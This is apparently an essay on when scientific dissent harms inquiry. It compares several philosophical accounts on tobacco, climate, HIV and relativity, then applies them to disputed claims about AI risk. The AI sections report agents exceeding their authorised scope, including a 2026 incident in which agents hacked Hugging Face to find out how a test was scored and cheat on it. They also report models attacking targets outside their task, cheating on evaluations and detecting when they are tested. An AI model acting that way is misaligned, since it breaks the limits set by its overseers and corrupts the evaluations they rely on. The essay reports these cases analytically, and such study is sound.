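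Dissent that leads people to reject AIDS treatments is among the clearest cases of harmful dissent, but it does not meet Biddle and Leuschner's third condition, which requires the dissenting research to protect producers at the public's expense. Drug companies lose money when people reject the treatments they sell. Vaccine scepticism also runs against the industry's interests. Unlike the tobacco companies, which tried to suppress warnings about their own product, Andrew Wakefield, the best-known scientist to question the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, was issuing a warning.

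As Miller points out, the two cases do not refute Biddle and Leuschner, because the four conditions are meant to be sufficient for harm, but not necessary. A counterexample would have to meet all four conditions without harming inquiry. The early dispute over smoking might contain one. Some critics prompted epidemiologists to improve their criteria for causation, and if one of them broke a standard in the industry's favour, that critic's research could have met all four conditions and still helped inquiry. Even this case would not be decisive, because Biddle and Leuschner claim only that harm is likely.

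HIV denial still limits how useful the conditions are. An official who applied them in South Africa would not have learned whether the denial was harmful, because dissent can fail the conditions and still do harm. Miller says that the third condition depends on whether producers sell the cause of the problem or its remedy. This gap is important because it will recur whenever they sell the remedy, since the consensus then serves their interests.

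Climate change is a weaker counterexample. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that climate scepticism hurts companies that sell alternative energy, so it does not clearly favour producers. But a finding that hurts one industry nearly always helps another. A ban on bisphenol A, for example, would benefit whoever makes the substitute. If such mixed effects were enough to fail the third condition, hardly any research would meet it, so we should read the condition as concerning the producers of whatever is alleged to be dangerous.

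Vaccine scepticism is also less uniform than HIV denial. John, in *Anti-Anti-Vaxx*, argues that dissent from scientific orthodoxy on vaccination is not inherently irrational, partly because knowledge about a population doesn't translate easily into knowledge about an individual. De Melo-Martín reports the philosopher Maya Goldenberg's similar view that hesitant parents may accept that vaccines are safe and effective for the public but worry about rare side effects in their own child. Such parents may not be rejecting a scientific conclusion, and grouping them with Wakefield makes vaccine scepticism look like a clearer case of detrimental dissent than it is.

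### Skewed research that reaches the public

One repair is to leave out motives and stakes, since they cause so much trouble. Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that a political or financial agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient for detrimental dissent, and neither are severe consequences outside science. Their criteria are instead that someone produces skewed research and that it reaches the public effectively.

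They do not claim that money is irrelevant. They rely on a distinction that Amadi (2017) explains in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*. A *contingent enabling factor* may have been necessary for the harm in a particular case, but it has this effect only in certain circumstances, whereas a *stable difference-maker* has its effect across a wide range of them. In the United States, the tobacco industry funded a campaign of doubt. In South Africa, a president's support gave a fringe theory its influence without any comparable industry. The source of support differed, but in both cases bad research reached people who could act on it.

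Amadi defines skewed research as work that claims to be scientific but does not follow the established methods and rules of science. The fault can occur anywhere between the first observation and the final theory, and it can come from incompetence as well as bias, so there is no need to prove what a researcher wanted. Amadi also points out that interests and campaigning are common in good science. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and his allies ran a well-organised campaign for their new chemistry, spreading their own terminology and controlling institutions and a journal, but the chemistry also succeeded on its merits.

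Low-stakes disputes offer some support for this account. Biddle and Leuschner expect a shoddy attack on relativity to do no harm today. But Wazeck's *Einstein's Opponents* describes fierce opposition to relativity in the 1920s, among the public as well as academics. No industry on the scale of tobacco or oil stood to lose from the theory, so dissent can evidently spread for other reasons. It is less clear whether the opposition slowed physics.

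The argument against Biddle and Leuschner is weaker than it looks, though, because they never said that either agendas or severe consequences were necessary or sufficient. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, the published version, makes the same claim about both.

The repair also leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because people who disagree about whether someone broke a rule will disagree about whether the research is skewed. Amadi describes the typical offender as someone who avoids peer review and goes straight to the public. McIntyre and McKitrick's 2005 paper appeared in a scientific journal before politicians used it, so avoiding peer review can't be essential. An editor reading a manuscript cannot know whether it will spread, so the account works better as an explanation after the event than as the predictive test the critics asked for.

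Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, notes that bad-faith dissent can also make settled controversies seem open. Its public dissemination can confuse people while research continues, as largely happened with smoking. Someone who counts that confusion as detrimental in itself is using a broader idea of harm than the loss of research.

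### Sharing the work of answering

Kristina Rolin, another philosopher of science, keeps Longino's norms but thinks the one about uptake should also require a fair distribution of epistemic responsibility, meaning the work of giving reasons and answering challenges. Under the original norm, a scientist could seem obliged to answer every objection, however often it was repeated. With Rolin's addition, we can also ask whether the dissenters are doing their share of this work.

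This idea suits the complaint about lost time well. After the detailed replies of 1959, it would have been fair to expect a critic of the smoking evidence to say what was wrong with them rather than make the epidemiologists start again. An editor could apply the idea by checking whether a manuscript addresses the published replies to its main objection, without needing to know who paid for the work or whether the authors were sincere.

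It is hard to decide what share of responsibility is fair. A retired engineer who finds a real error in a climate data set may not have the time or library access to read twenty years of replies, while a tobacco company can pay for a new study every time scientists answer the last one. If we measure responsibility by effort, rich dissenters will meet the requirement easily and poor ones will struggle. A fair standard would have to depend on whether a new contribution changes the argument, which people who know the subject would have to judge. Rolin's requirement is therefore much more useful against simple repetition than against a well-funded campaign that produces new material.

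### Miller's three conditions

Miller wants to keep Biddle and Leuschner's concern with who suffers from error while dropping their reference to producers. On his account, dissent has to satisfy three conditions, and it is detrimental if it fails any one of them:

1. *Political legitimacy.* The dissenting view came from a politically legitimate process of producing knowledge. If a government has acted on it, the government adopted it through a legitimate process too.
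2. *Fairness.* The risks of error that would follow from accepting the dissent, with their harms and benefits, would fall fairly on different groups in society.
3. *Workable evidential thresholds.* The dissenters demand an amount of evidence that allows researchers to make meaningful claims, and they have not knowingly made certain results unlikely from the start.

The condition about thresholds is the clearest. Miller allows some freedom in choosing a significance level, since 4.6 or 6 per cent would have served as well as 5, but he rules out 45 per cent because researchers would then accept results barely better than chance. He also describes a study designed to miss a harmful effect. In 2001 an industry researcher tested maize genetically modified to poison rootworms. After eight days almost all the ladybirds that had eaten it were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording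 after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. We can see what is wrong with that study without a theory of motives or justice.

Political legitimacy is much vaguer. Miller suggests that it would rule out massive lobbying and require adequate representation of the public and of the people affected. He also cites research showing that political cultures differ greatly in which processes they consider legitimate, so the same study might be acceptable in one country and detrimental in another. Democratic approval is not a reliable safeguard either. Mbeki was an elected president, but his election did not improve the evidence about HIV. Amadi discusses a related proposal by Intemann, which judges the values in research by whether they serve democratically endorsed aims, and mentions the objection that a group could adopt the aim of stalling regulation.

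Miller deliberately offers no theory of which distributions of risk are fair. He thinks ethicists and political philosophers can debate the question and societies can settle it as they do other political questions. This is reasonable when everyone can see who bears the risk. But Katherine Furman, reviewing de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book, points out that technical decisions often contain value judgements that laypeople cannot see. Her example is a consumer price index, for which economists must decide how much weight to give different households. A citizen has to know a fair amount of economics to notice that this is a choice.

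Miller's biggest change is to how the conditions combine. Biddle and Leuschner condemn dissent only when all four of their conditions hold, whereas Miller condemns it for failing any one of his. This lets him deal with HIV denial, but it also gives him many more ways to condemn dissent that does no harm. A shoddy attack on relativity that used a hopeless evidential threshold would fail his third condition even if nobody read it. That verdict fits the critics' definition of inappropriate dissent, since such a paper has no benefits, but it loses Biddle and Leuschner's distinction between bad science and dissent that impedes inquiry.

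### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Miller's fairness condition is hard to apply when the dispute is partly about what is dangerous. Doctors say that withholding treatment from people with AIDS exposes them to an unfair risk, and those who deny that HIV causes AIDS say the same about giving it. Each side could use the condition to condemn the other.

Miller's tie-breaker is to judge the risks by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. He calls a consensus *knowledge-based* when the best explanation of the agreement is that people know what they agree on. Agreement has three other possible explanations. People may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth, such as keeping the peace. They may be right only by luck. Or they may have been unlucky enough to be misled or biased in the same direction. If we can rule these out, knowledge is the best explanation.

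We can't look directly into the minds of a thousand scientists, so Miller gives three marks to look for:

1. *Social calibration.* The researchers mean the same things by the same terms and share basic background assumptions. Without this, they may only appear to agree.
2. *Apparent consilience of evidence.* The consensus seems to rest on varied evidence from different techniques and methods. A single faulty method is then unlikely to explain it.
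3. *Social diversity.* People of different kinds share the consensus, such as men and women, liberals and conservatives, and researchers in public and private employment. This makes a common interest or prejudice a less plausible explanation.

Miller does not require unanimity. He cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's argument that complete agreement is suspicious, because coercion or groupthink would explain it better than knowledge would.

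The marks work best together. The biologists who thought of the egg as passive were well calibrated in the sense that they shared background assumptions, but those assumptions were part of the problem, and a more varied group might have noticed this. Diversity also matters for Mbeki's suspicion of racism, because an official who took it seriously could ask whether scientists in Africa, and scientists with no connection to Western institutions, had reached the same conclusion about HIV.

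Miller thinks the medical consensus on HIV arguably has all three marks. He attributes the dissent to a few scientists, mainly Duesberg, who were personally invested in their own theory and obtained political support. It follows that denying treatment is what exposes patients to unfair risk. This is surely the right answer, but Miller gives no evidence for his explanation of the dissent, saying he had no space for it. His explanation also brings motives back into the test, and personal investment in a theory is no easier to establish than greed. He does at least require the consensus to pass a separate examination, so accusing the dissenters is never enough by itself.

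One might object that this method would have condemned Copernicus. Miller replies that Copernicus guessed correctly but did not know that the earth goes round the sun. He could not explain why the earth seems to stand still, or why the stars do not appear to shift as the earth moves, as his theory predicted they would. The consensus of his day was not knowledge-based either, because the Church maintained it and blocked other views. A sound test should allow for cases like this, where neither side had knowledge, but it would not help an official who needed to choose between them.

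The tie-breaker also makes the three conditions less important than they first appear. Once an official has established that the consensus on HIV is knowledge-based, the official already has good reason to rely on it and approve the treatment, whatever they think about fairness. Miller mainly wants to determine which scientists to trust, and the marks of a knowledge-based consensus largely settle that. But they do not establish that the dissent impedes research, since a mistaken minority might be harmless or even useful.

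### Can unfairness be an epistemic fault?

A view can impose unfair risks and still be true, so it is odd to count unfairness as a failure of research. Miller answers that producing scientific claims already involves values. Researchers need values to make principled choices where evidence alone does not settle the matter, such as how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. He argues that if those values are flawed, so are the resulting claims.

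Miller considers the objection that an evil genius might threaten to destroy the northern hemisphere if people accept that bacteria cause disease. Accepting the theory would then impose an unfair risk on everyone who lives there, even though the theory is sound. Miller replies that the risk does not come from the theory, because the genius could have made the same threat about any other theory. He doubts that anyone could easily find a realistic case in which the risk follows from accepting the theory itself.

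Such cases are easy to find. Suppose a careful team concludes, against the consensus, that a vaccine causes a rare but serious illness. If people accept this and the team is wrong, some parents will refuse the vaccine, and babies who had no say will catch the disease. The risk follows directly from accepting the conclusion, and it falls on people who can't protect themselves. Yet the team may have done excellent research that a health authority would want to see. A careful study that finds a disputed chemical safe is similar, since the people exposed will suffer if the study is wrong.

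Miller could answer that officials can make the risk fairer by checking the result quickly or offering a different vaccine. But then the same research could count as detrimental dissent or not, depending on what the officials do.

His argument about values works for choices made within the research. Using insensitive rats and stopping the count of dead ladybirds after seven days made the results less informative and was unfair to anyone who relied on them. The vaccine team made no such choice. Amadi describes a distinction that the philosopher Heather Douglas draws between two roles for values. Values play an *indirect* role when we use them to decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. They play a *direct* role when they are themselves the reason for accepting or rejecting something. Douglas thinks a direct role is fine when scientists choose what to study, but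 usually not when they assess the results. Condemning the vaccine team's work because accepting it could hurt babies would give values a direct role at the wrong stage.

Unfairness is an epistemic fault when it enters through the methods and makes the results less reliable. When it comes only from the consequences of acting on a result, it is a good reason for officials to demand stronger evidence before they act, and it can also be a serious political wrong. Nash (2018), in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent*, treats the harms of dissent as political, and so doesn't have to show that every unjust use of science is also bad science.

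### The accounts applied to four cases

The table applies each account to the tobacco industry's denial, the hockey stick papers, HIV denial and an imagined, shoddy present-day attack on relativity. Biddle and Leuschner themselves judged the hockey stick papers, and Miller judged HIV denial. Most of the other entries extend the accounts using the facts already given. "No verdict" means that the account leaves open whether the dissent is detrimental.

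| Account | Tobacco | Climate | HIV | Relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions | Detrimental | Detrimental, if the critics broke a shared standard | No verdict, because the dissent does not protect producers | No verdict, because little depends on the answer outside physics |
| Skewed research and effective public dissemination | Detrimental | Detrimental, if the research was skewed | Detrimental, if the research was skewed, since a president promoted it | Not detrimental unless it reaches the public |
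| Longino's norms with Rolin's fair share of answering | Detrimental once the companies repeated objections that scientists had answered | Detrimental where critics repeated answered objections | Depends on whether the dissenters dealt with the replies to them | Not detrimental unless physicists have to keep answering it |
| Miller's legitimacy, fairness and workable thresholds | Detrimental, because smokers and people near them bore the risk | Detrimental, if the risk to poor countries and future generations is unfair | Detrimental, once the tie-breaker settles which risk is real | Detrimental if its evidential threshold is unworkable, even if nobody reads it |

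## Establishing what is settled about AI risk

Dissent can delay a warranted conclusion only if there is one, so a reader judging a dispute about AI has to begin by writing down exactly what the dissenter denies. In 1964 it mattered whether a critic doubted that smoking causes lung cancer or that it causes bladder cancer. People who argue about "AI risk" disagree about claims that are at least as far apart, and four of them come up constantly:

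1. Current AI agents sometimes act outside their authorised scope. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and its authorised scope is whatever the people in charge have permitted it to do.
2. Advanced AI carries a non-negligible chance of catastrophe.
3. Catastrophe is likely unless development stops.
4. Present safeguards are good enough for the next systems.

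The first claim is settled, the second is warranted if read modestly, the third is open, and the fourth has little support. People often switch between these claims mid-argument. For example, they may accuse a sceptic who rejects the third claim of denying the first, or a pessimist may present good evidence for the first claim as if it established the third.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

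The best evidence for the first claim is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know the break-in was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI later invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it.

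Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found related behaviour in simulations. When the institute switched off the cyber safeguards on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked targets outside its task, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

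It is hard to believe that the companies were using the July incident as advertising, even though a dangerous model is also a powerful one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The evidence also comes from a victim, two developers, outside investigators and a government laboratory, all of whom would have to be mistaken or dishonest for the first claim to be false.

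The claim is only that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a few good cases are enough to establish it. Most of these cases happened in security tests, where people had told the agents to break into things, so we can infer little from them about how often agents exceed their instructions when they book flights or write code. They also don't show that any agent wanted to harm people. A sceptic who blames the July incident on poor test design still accepts that it happened, but someone who says that agents only ever do what they are told is rejecting a warranted conclusion.

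### The chance of catastrophe

Nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes, so the evidence for the second claim is mostly expert opinion. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

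The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 survey wording, reproduced in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts also asks two other versions of the question. With all three versions pooled, 51 per cent of 1,489 people gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

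A median of 10 per cent does not mean that the field has settled on that figure, because these researchers disagree. Kauk reports that in 2023 the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the sample represents the field. Nine in ten people invited did not answer, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe how they measured and tried to reduce such bias. But such checks can only compare what is already known about everyone invited, and nobody knows the opinions of those who did not answer. AI Impacts itself thinks the new survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. This could bias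 the result in either direction, since those researchers have seen the newest systems but also have money and careers invested in them.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns different versions of the question to test whether wording matters, and that in 2023 the median answer to every version was 5 or 10 per cent. This is a good reply to the worry that one phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to Scientific American, because every version still raises the subject of extinction. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a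 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate. But it is a misuse of the survey to cite it as evidence that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical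 tasks.

Which figure matters more depends on the chance of rapid progress. An earlier summary of the panel's views, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, though a reader replied that the summary had misreported the answers. Two experts could agree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be and still give very different overall estimates, because one expects it soon and the other doesn't.

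*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from a panel of 272 experts. Using the Delphi method, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and then revised their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid.

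Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". The Delphi panel's definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, while the Forecasting Research Institute's required more than 800 million deaths at today's population. The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and its median expert gave that a 62 per cent chance by 2050. A newspaper could therefore cite the institute's panel to report either that experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not or that they think it very unlikely, depending on which definition it used.

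In the most official assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February that AI systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving at some of the skills this would take. The contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned loudly about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for doubting such warnings. Contributing does not commit anyone to every sentence, but a report that people with such different views put their names to is less likely to reflect one faction's prejudices.

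This evidence supports a modest version of the second claim. Several groups with different training and incentives have considered the question, and the typical answer in each is well above zero. To call the risk negligible, a sceptic would need a reason to be very confident that all of them are wrong. The claim is still much less secure than the first, because it rests on judgement about something unprecedented. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. A sceptic who argues for 1 per cent is therefore not denying anything settled.

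Calling a risk "non-negligible" is also partly a judgement about its consequences. IDM notes that many systems for managing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. For an outcome as bad as extinction, most people would call a far smaller chance intolerable too.

### Catastrophe unless development stops

The third claim is much stronger. Its best-known defenders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of their book, AI will keep improving past the human level, and a system will not keep the goals developers gave it in training once it can rewrite itself. Developers also train neural networks rather than design them part by part, so they can't inspect what a system is planning.

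Each step is disputed. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) grants that some experimental systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but argues that these results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. This describes the evidence fairly, but it does not rule out such an acceleration in the future.

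Most of the people behind the public warnings of September 2026 do not go as far as Yudkowsky and Soares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic saying that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These are all versions of the second claim. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, comes closest to the third when he compares humanity's prospects to a coin toss.

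In the AI Impacts survey, only 26 per cent of researchers gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 25 per cent, so at most 26 per cent can have thought it more likely than not. This does not quite measure support for the third claim, which is about what will happen *unless* development stops. A researcher who expected governments to stop development in time could accept the claim and still give a low number. It seems unlikely that many respondents reasoned this way in 2024, but the results do not rule it out.

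Support for slowing down is not a good measure either. Kommersant's *Politico* points out that someone can be unsure how likely a catastrophe is and still want a pause so that developers can put controls in place first. AI Impacts asked researchers what worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported a much more recent poll, from October 2026, in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Only 9.7 per cent of the 103 expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, and 48.5 per cent expected a fairly or very good one.

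The third claim is therefore open. A sceptic who rejects it is not resisting a warranted conclusion, but the opposite claim, that catastrophe is unlikely even if development continues at full speed, is not warranted either. A pessimist who accepts the third claim disagrees with most experts, but those experts have not settled the question and admit they do not know how to. Neither the sceptic's nor the pessimist's position on this claim can count as harmful dissent under Biddle and Leuschner's test.

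### Whether present safeguards are enough

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the fourth claim. But a company relies on something like it whenever it trains a more capable model and keeps its old precautions, as does a government that allows this.

The developers' own conduct in 2026 is the strongest evidence against it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Executives have commercial reasons for much of what they say, and slower development might suit a company that is ahead, but it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by withholding a finished product.

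Outside evidence supports the same conclusion. The Delphi panel estimated how far affordable precautions would reduce each of its 24 risks. It expected every risk to fall, but each still had at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and five stayed above 10 per cent. Bengio and his colleagues also warned in February that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a safeguard that relies on testing.

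This evidence shows that nobody is entitled to treat the fourth claim as settled. A pessimist who rejects it is therefore not dissenting from a warranted conclusion, even where ministers and investors take it for granted. The evidence does not prove that the next systems will get out of control, and the shelved release could even be counted as a success, since the tests found the problem before the public got the model.

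### Who counts as the dissenter

Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century would be well below the median of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, and would probably count as a sceptic among them. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2 per cent is the median expert's estimate if progress is slow. Among the current and former laboratory staff whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed in 2026, the same view would seem reckless. Palisade admits that those interviews, which include Irving's, are not a representative sample. The three groups did not answer identical questions, but people quote their numbers side by side as if they had.

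Whether ordinary people are more pessimistic than experts depends on what they are asked. Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after the resignation at Anthropic was in the news. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. The poll also found that 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found the public much less worried than experts about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35 per cent by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 70 per cent for superforecasters.

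Each group of experts also has a weakness as a standard. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but most have no training in forecasting. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Safety staff at the laboratories see the newest models first, but people who already fear AI are more likely to take those jobs. A reader has to choose a reference group, and should name it and keep to it. It is unfair to call one person a dissenter for disagreeing with the laboratories and another for disagreeing with the government.

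Whether a group's members reached their view separately also matters. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks their position is unlikely to be an independent judgement. The models have probably learned the number from people, so their agreement is not a knowledge-based consensus in Miller's sense.

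The same thing may be happening among people, to a lesser extent. Ten per cent is the AI Impacts median, the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for rapid progress, Hinton's "not unreasonable" estimate and the threshold that Hubinger chose. It is also a round number familiar to people in the field. Some of these estimates may have been influenced by the others, in which case there is less evidence for 10 per cent than there seems to be.

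### Which standards exist

Biddle and Leuschner's second condition can be used only in a field that has conventional standards, as toxicology did for choosing test animals. AI risk researchers borrow many of their standards from other fields and do not yet have agreed rules for some of their own most important measurements.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of work by a skilled person. Models sometimes cheat on these tasks, for example by passing the automatic check without doing the work. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for this model, depending on how it scored the cheating. Treating a cheated task as a failure gave 11.3 hours, a more lenient treatment gave 71 hours, and the most lenient gave more than 270.

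The highest estimate for the same model is at least 24 times the lowest. A company that wants to know how much honest work it can get from the model should count cheating as failure. But that may understate the model's abilities, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. A security team may also regard skilful cheating as an ability worth measuring. METR did not consider the figures robust. Until the field agrees on a convention, a sceptic who uses 11.3 hours and a pessimist who uses 270 are both following a defensible method, and we can criticise them only for hiding the other figures.

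Forecasts have a similar problem. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. When it asked about every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. One would expect machines that can do every task to be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is very odd, and AI Impacts says it does not know why it is so large. A sceptic who quotes the later date and a pessimist who quotes the earlier one are both quoting the survey accurately.

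The rules are much clearer where researchers use a method from an older field. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work in biology. It assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The main outcome was completing a whole set of tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) did. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, the researchers combined the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

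A sceptic would be wrong to cite this study as proof that AI does not help or that it gets in the way, because a difference of one person is almost no evidence and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. It would also be a mistake for a pessimist to announce that AI makes beginners 40 per cent more likely to succeed, since the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and is compatible with AI reducing success by a quarter or more than doubling it. To avoid both errors, researchers following the usual rules for clinical trials choose the main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick a flattering one afterwards, and do not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there is none.

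The trial leaves the question open, and it provides no evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones it tested. Either side could misuse the trial without changing any of its numbers, and a reader could notice this by knowing only the rules about main outcomes and intervals.

### Misleading people with sound studies

Some dissent misleads people even though every study it relies on is sound. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers of science James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner built a mathematical model of this based on the tobacco industry's methods.

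In the model, scientists compare two options. They already know how often the first one works, and the second is slightly better. Each scientist runs some trials, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Over time the scientists usually discover that the second option is better. A group of policymakers does no research but updates in the same rational way on whatever results it hears about. A propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer the first option, and can pursue this without faking anything, for example by passing on only those of the independent scientists' results that happen to favour it. In many runs of the model the scientists reach the truth while the policymakers become confident of the opposite.

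Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose that an old safeguard blocks half of all attacks on an AI system and a new one blocks 60 per cent. Forty teams each test the new safeguard on ten attacks. By chance alone, it will block five or fewer in about 37 per cent of these studies, so about fifteen teams will find it no better than the old one. In those fifteen studies it blocks 44 per cent of attacks on average. If someone sends an official only these reports, the official will see 150 honest trials by fifteen independent teams and reasonably conclude that the new safeguard is worse.

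The company that sells the new safeguard could use the same trick to make it look far better than it is. About 38 per cent of the studies will have seven or more successes, and the company could circulate only those, which average 76 per cent.

Larger studies make such a campaign much harder. If each team runs 100 trials, only about 3 per cent of the studies will record 50 successes or fewer, so we should expect about one such result from forty teams. The danger is therefore greatest in a field with many small studies and modest effects, and research on AI has a lot of both. A single recorded conversation with a chatbot, for example, is a study with one trial, whether the chatbot behaves well or badly.

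Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner also found that journalists can have the same effect without meaning to. A reporter who always presents one study from each side, for the sake of fairness, makes the two results look equally common to the official, which is misleading if one result is actually three times as common as the other.

The proposed tests of dissent can miss selective reporting. Each of the fifteen studies follows conventional standards, so Biddle and Leuschner's second condition does not hold, and Le Bihan and Amadi would find no skewed research. Nor did any team rig its trials in the way Miller forbids. One could extend any of these accounts by treating the collection of studies as a piece of research itself. Scientists who review literature already have a suitable rule, which is to decide in advance what to search for and then include everything that qualifies.

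When a sceptic cites the main outcome of the biology trial, or a pessimist cites the July attack, readers can apply that rule by asking how many other trials and tests there have been and what the results were. An honest advocate of either view should be able to answer, or at least admit to not having looked.

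## Working out who bears the cost of each error

Two people can agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to act. One thinks a precaution would do very little harm, while the other expects it to delay medicines that millions of people need. To judge either of them fairly, we have to separate what they believe about the danger from how much harm they think each mistake would do, and medicine has a simple formula for this.

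### The threshold for acting

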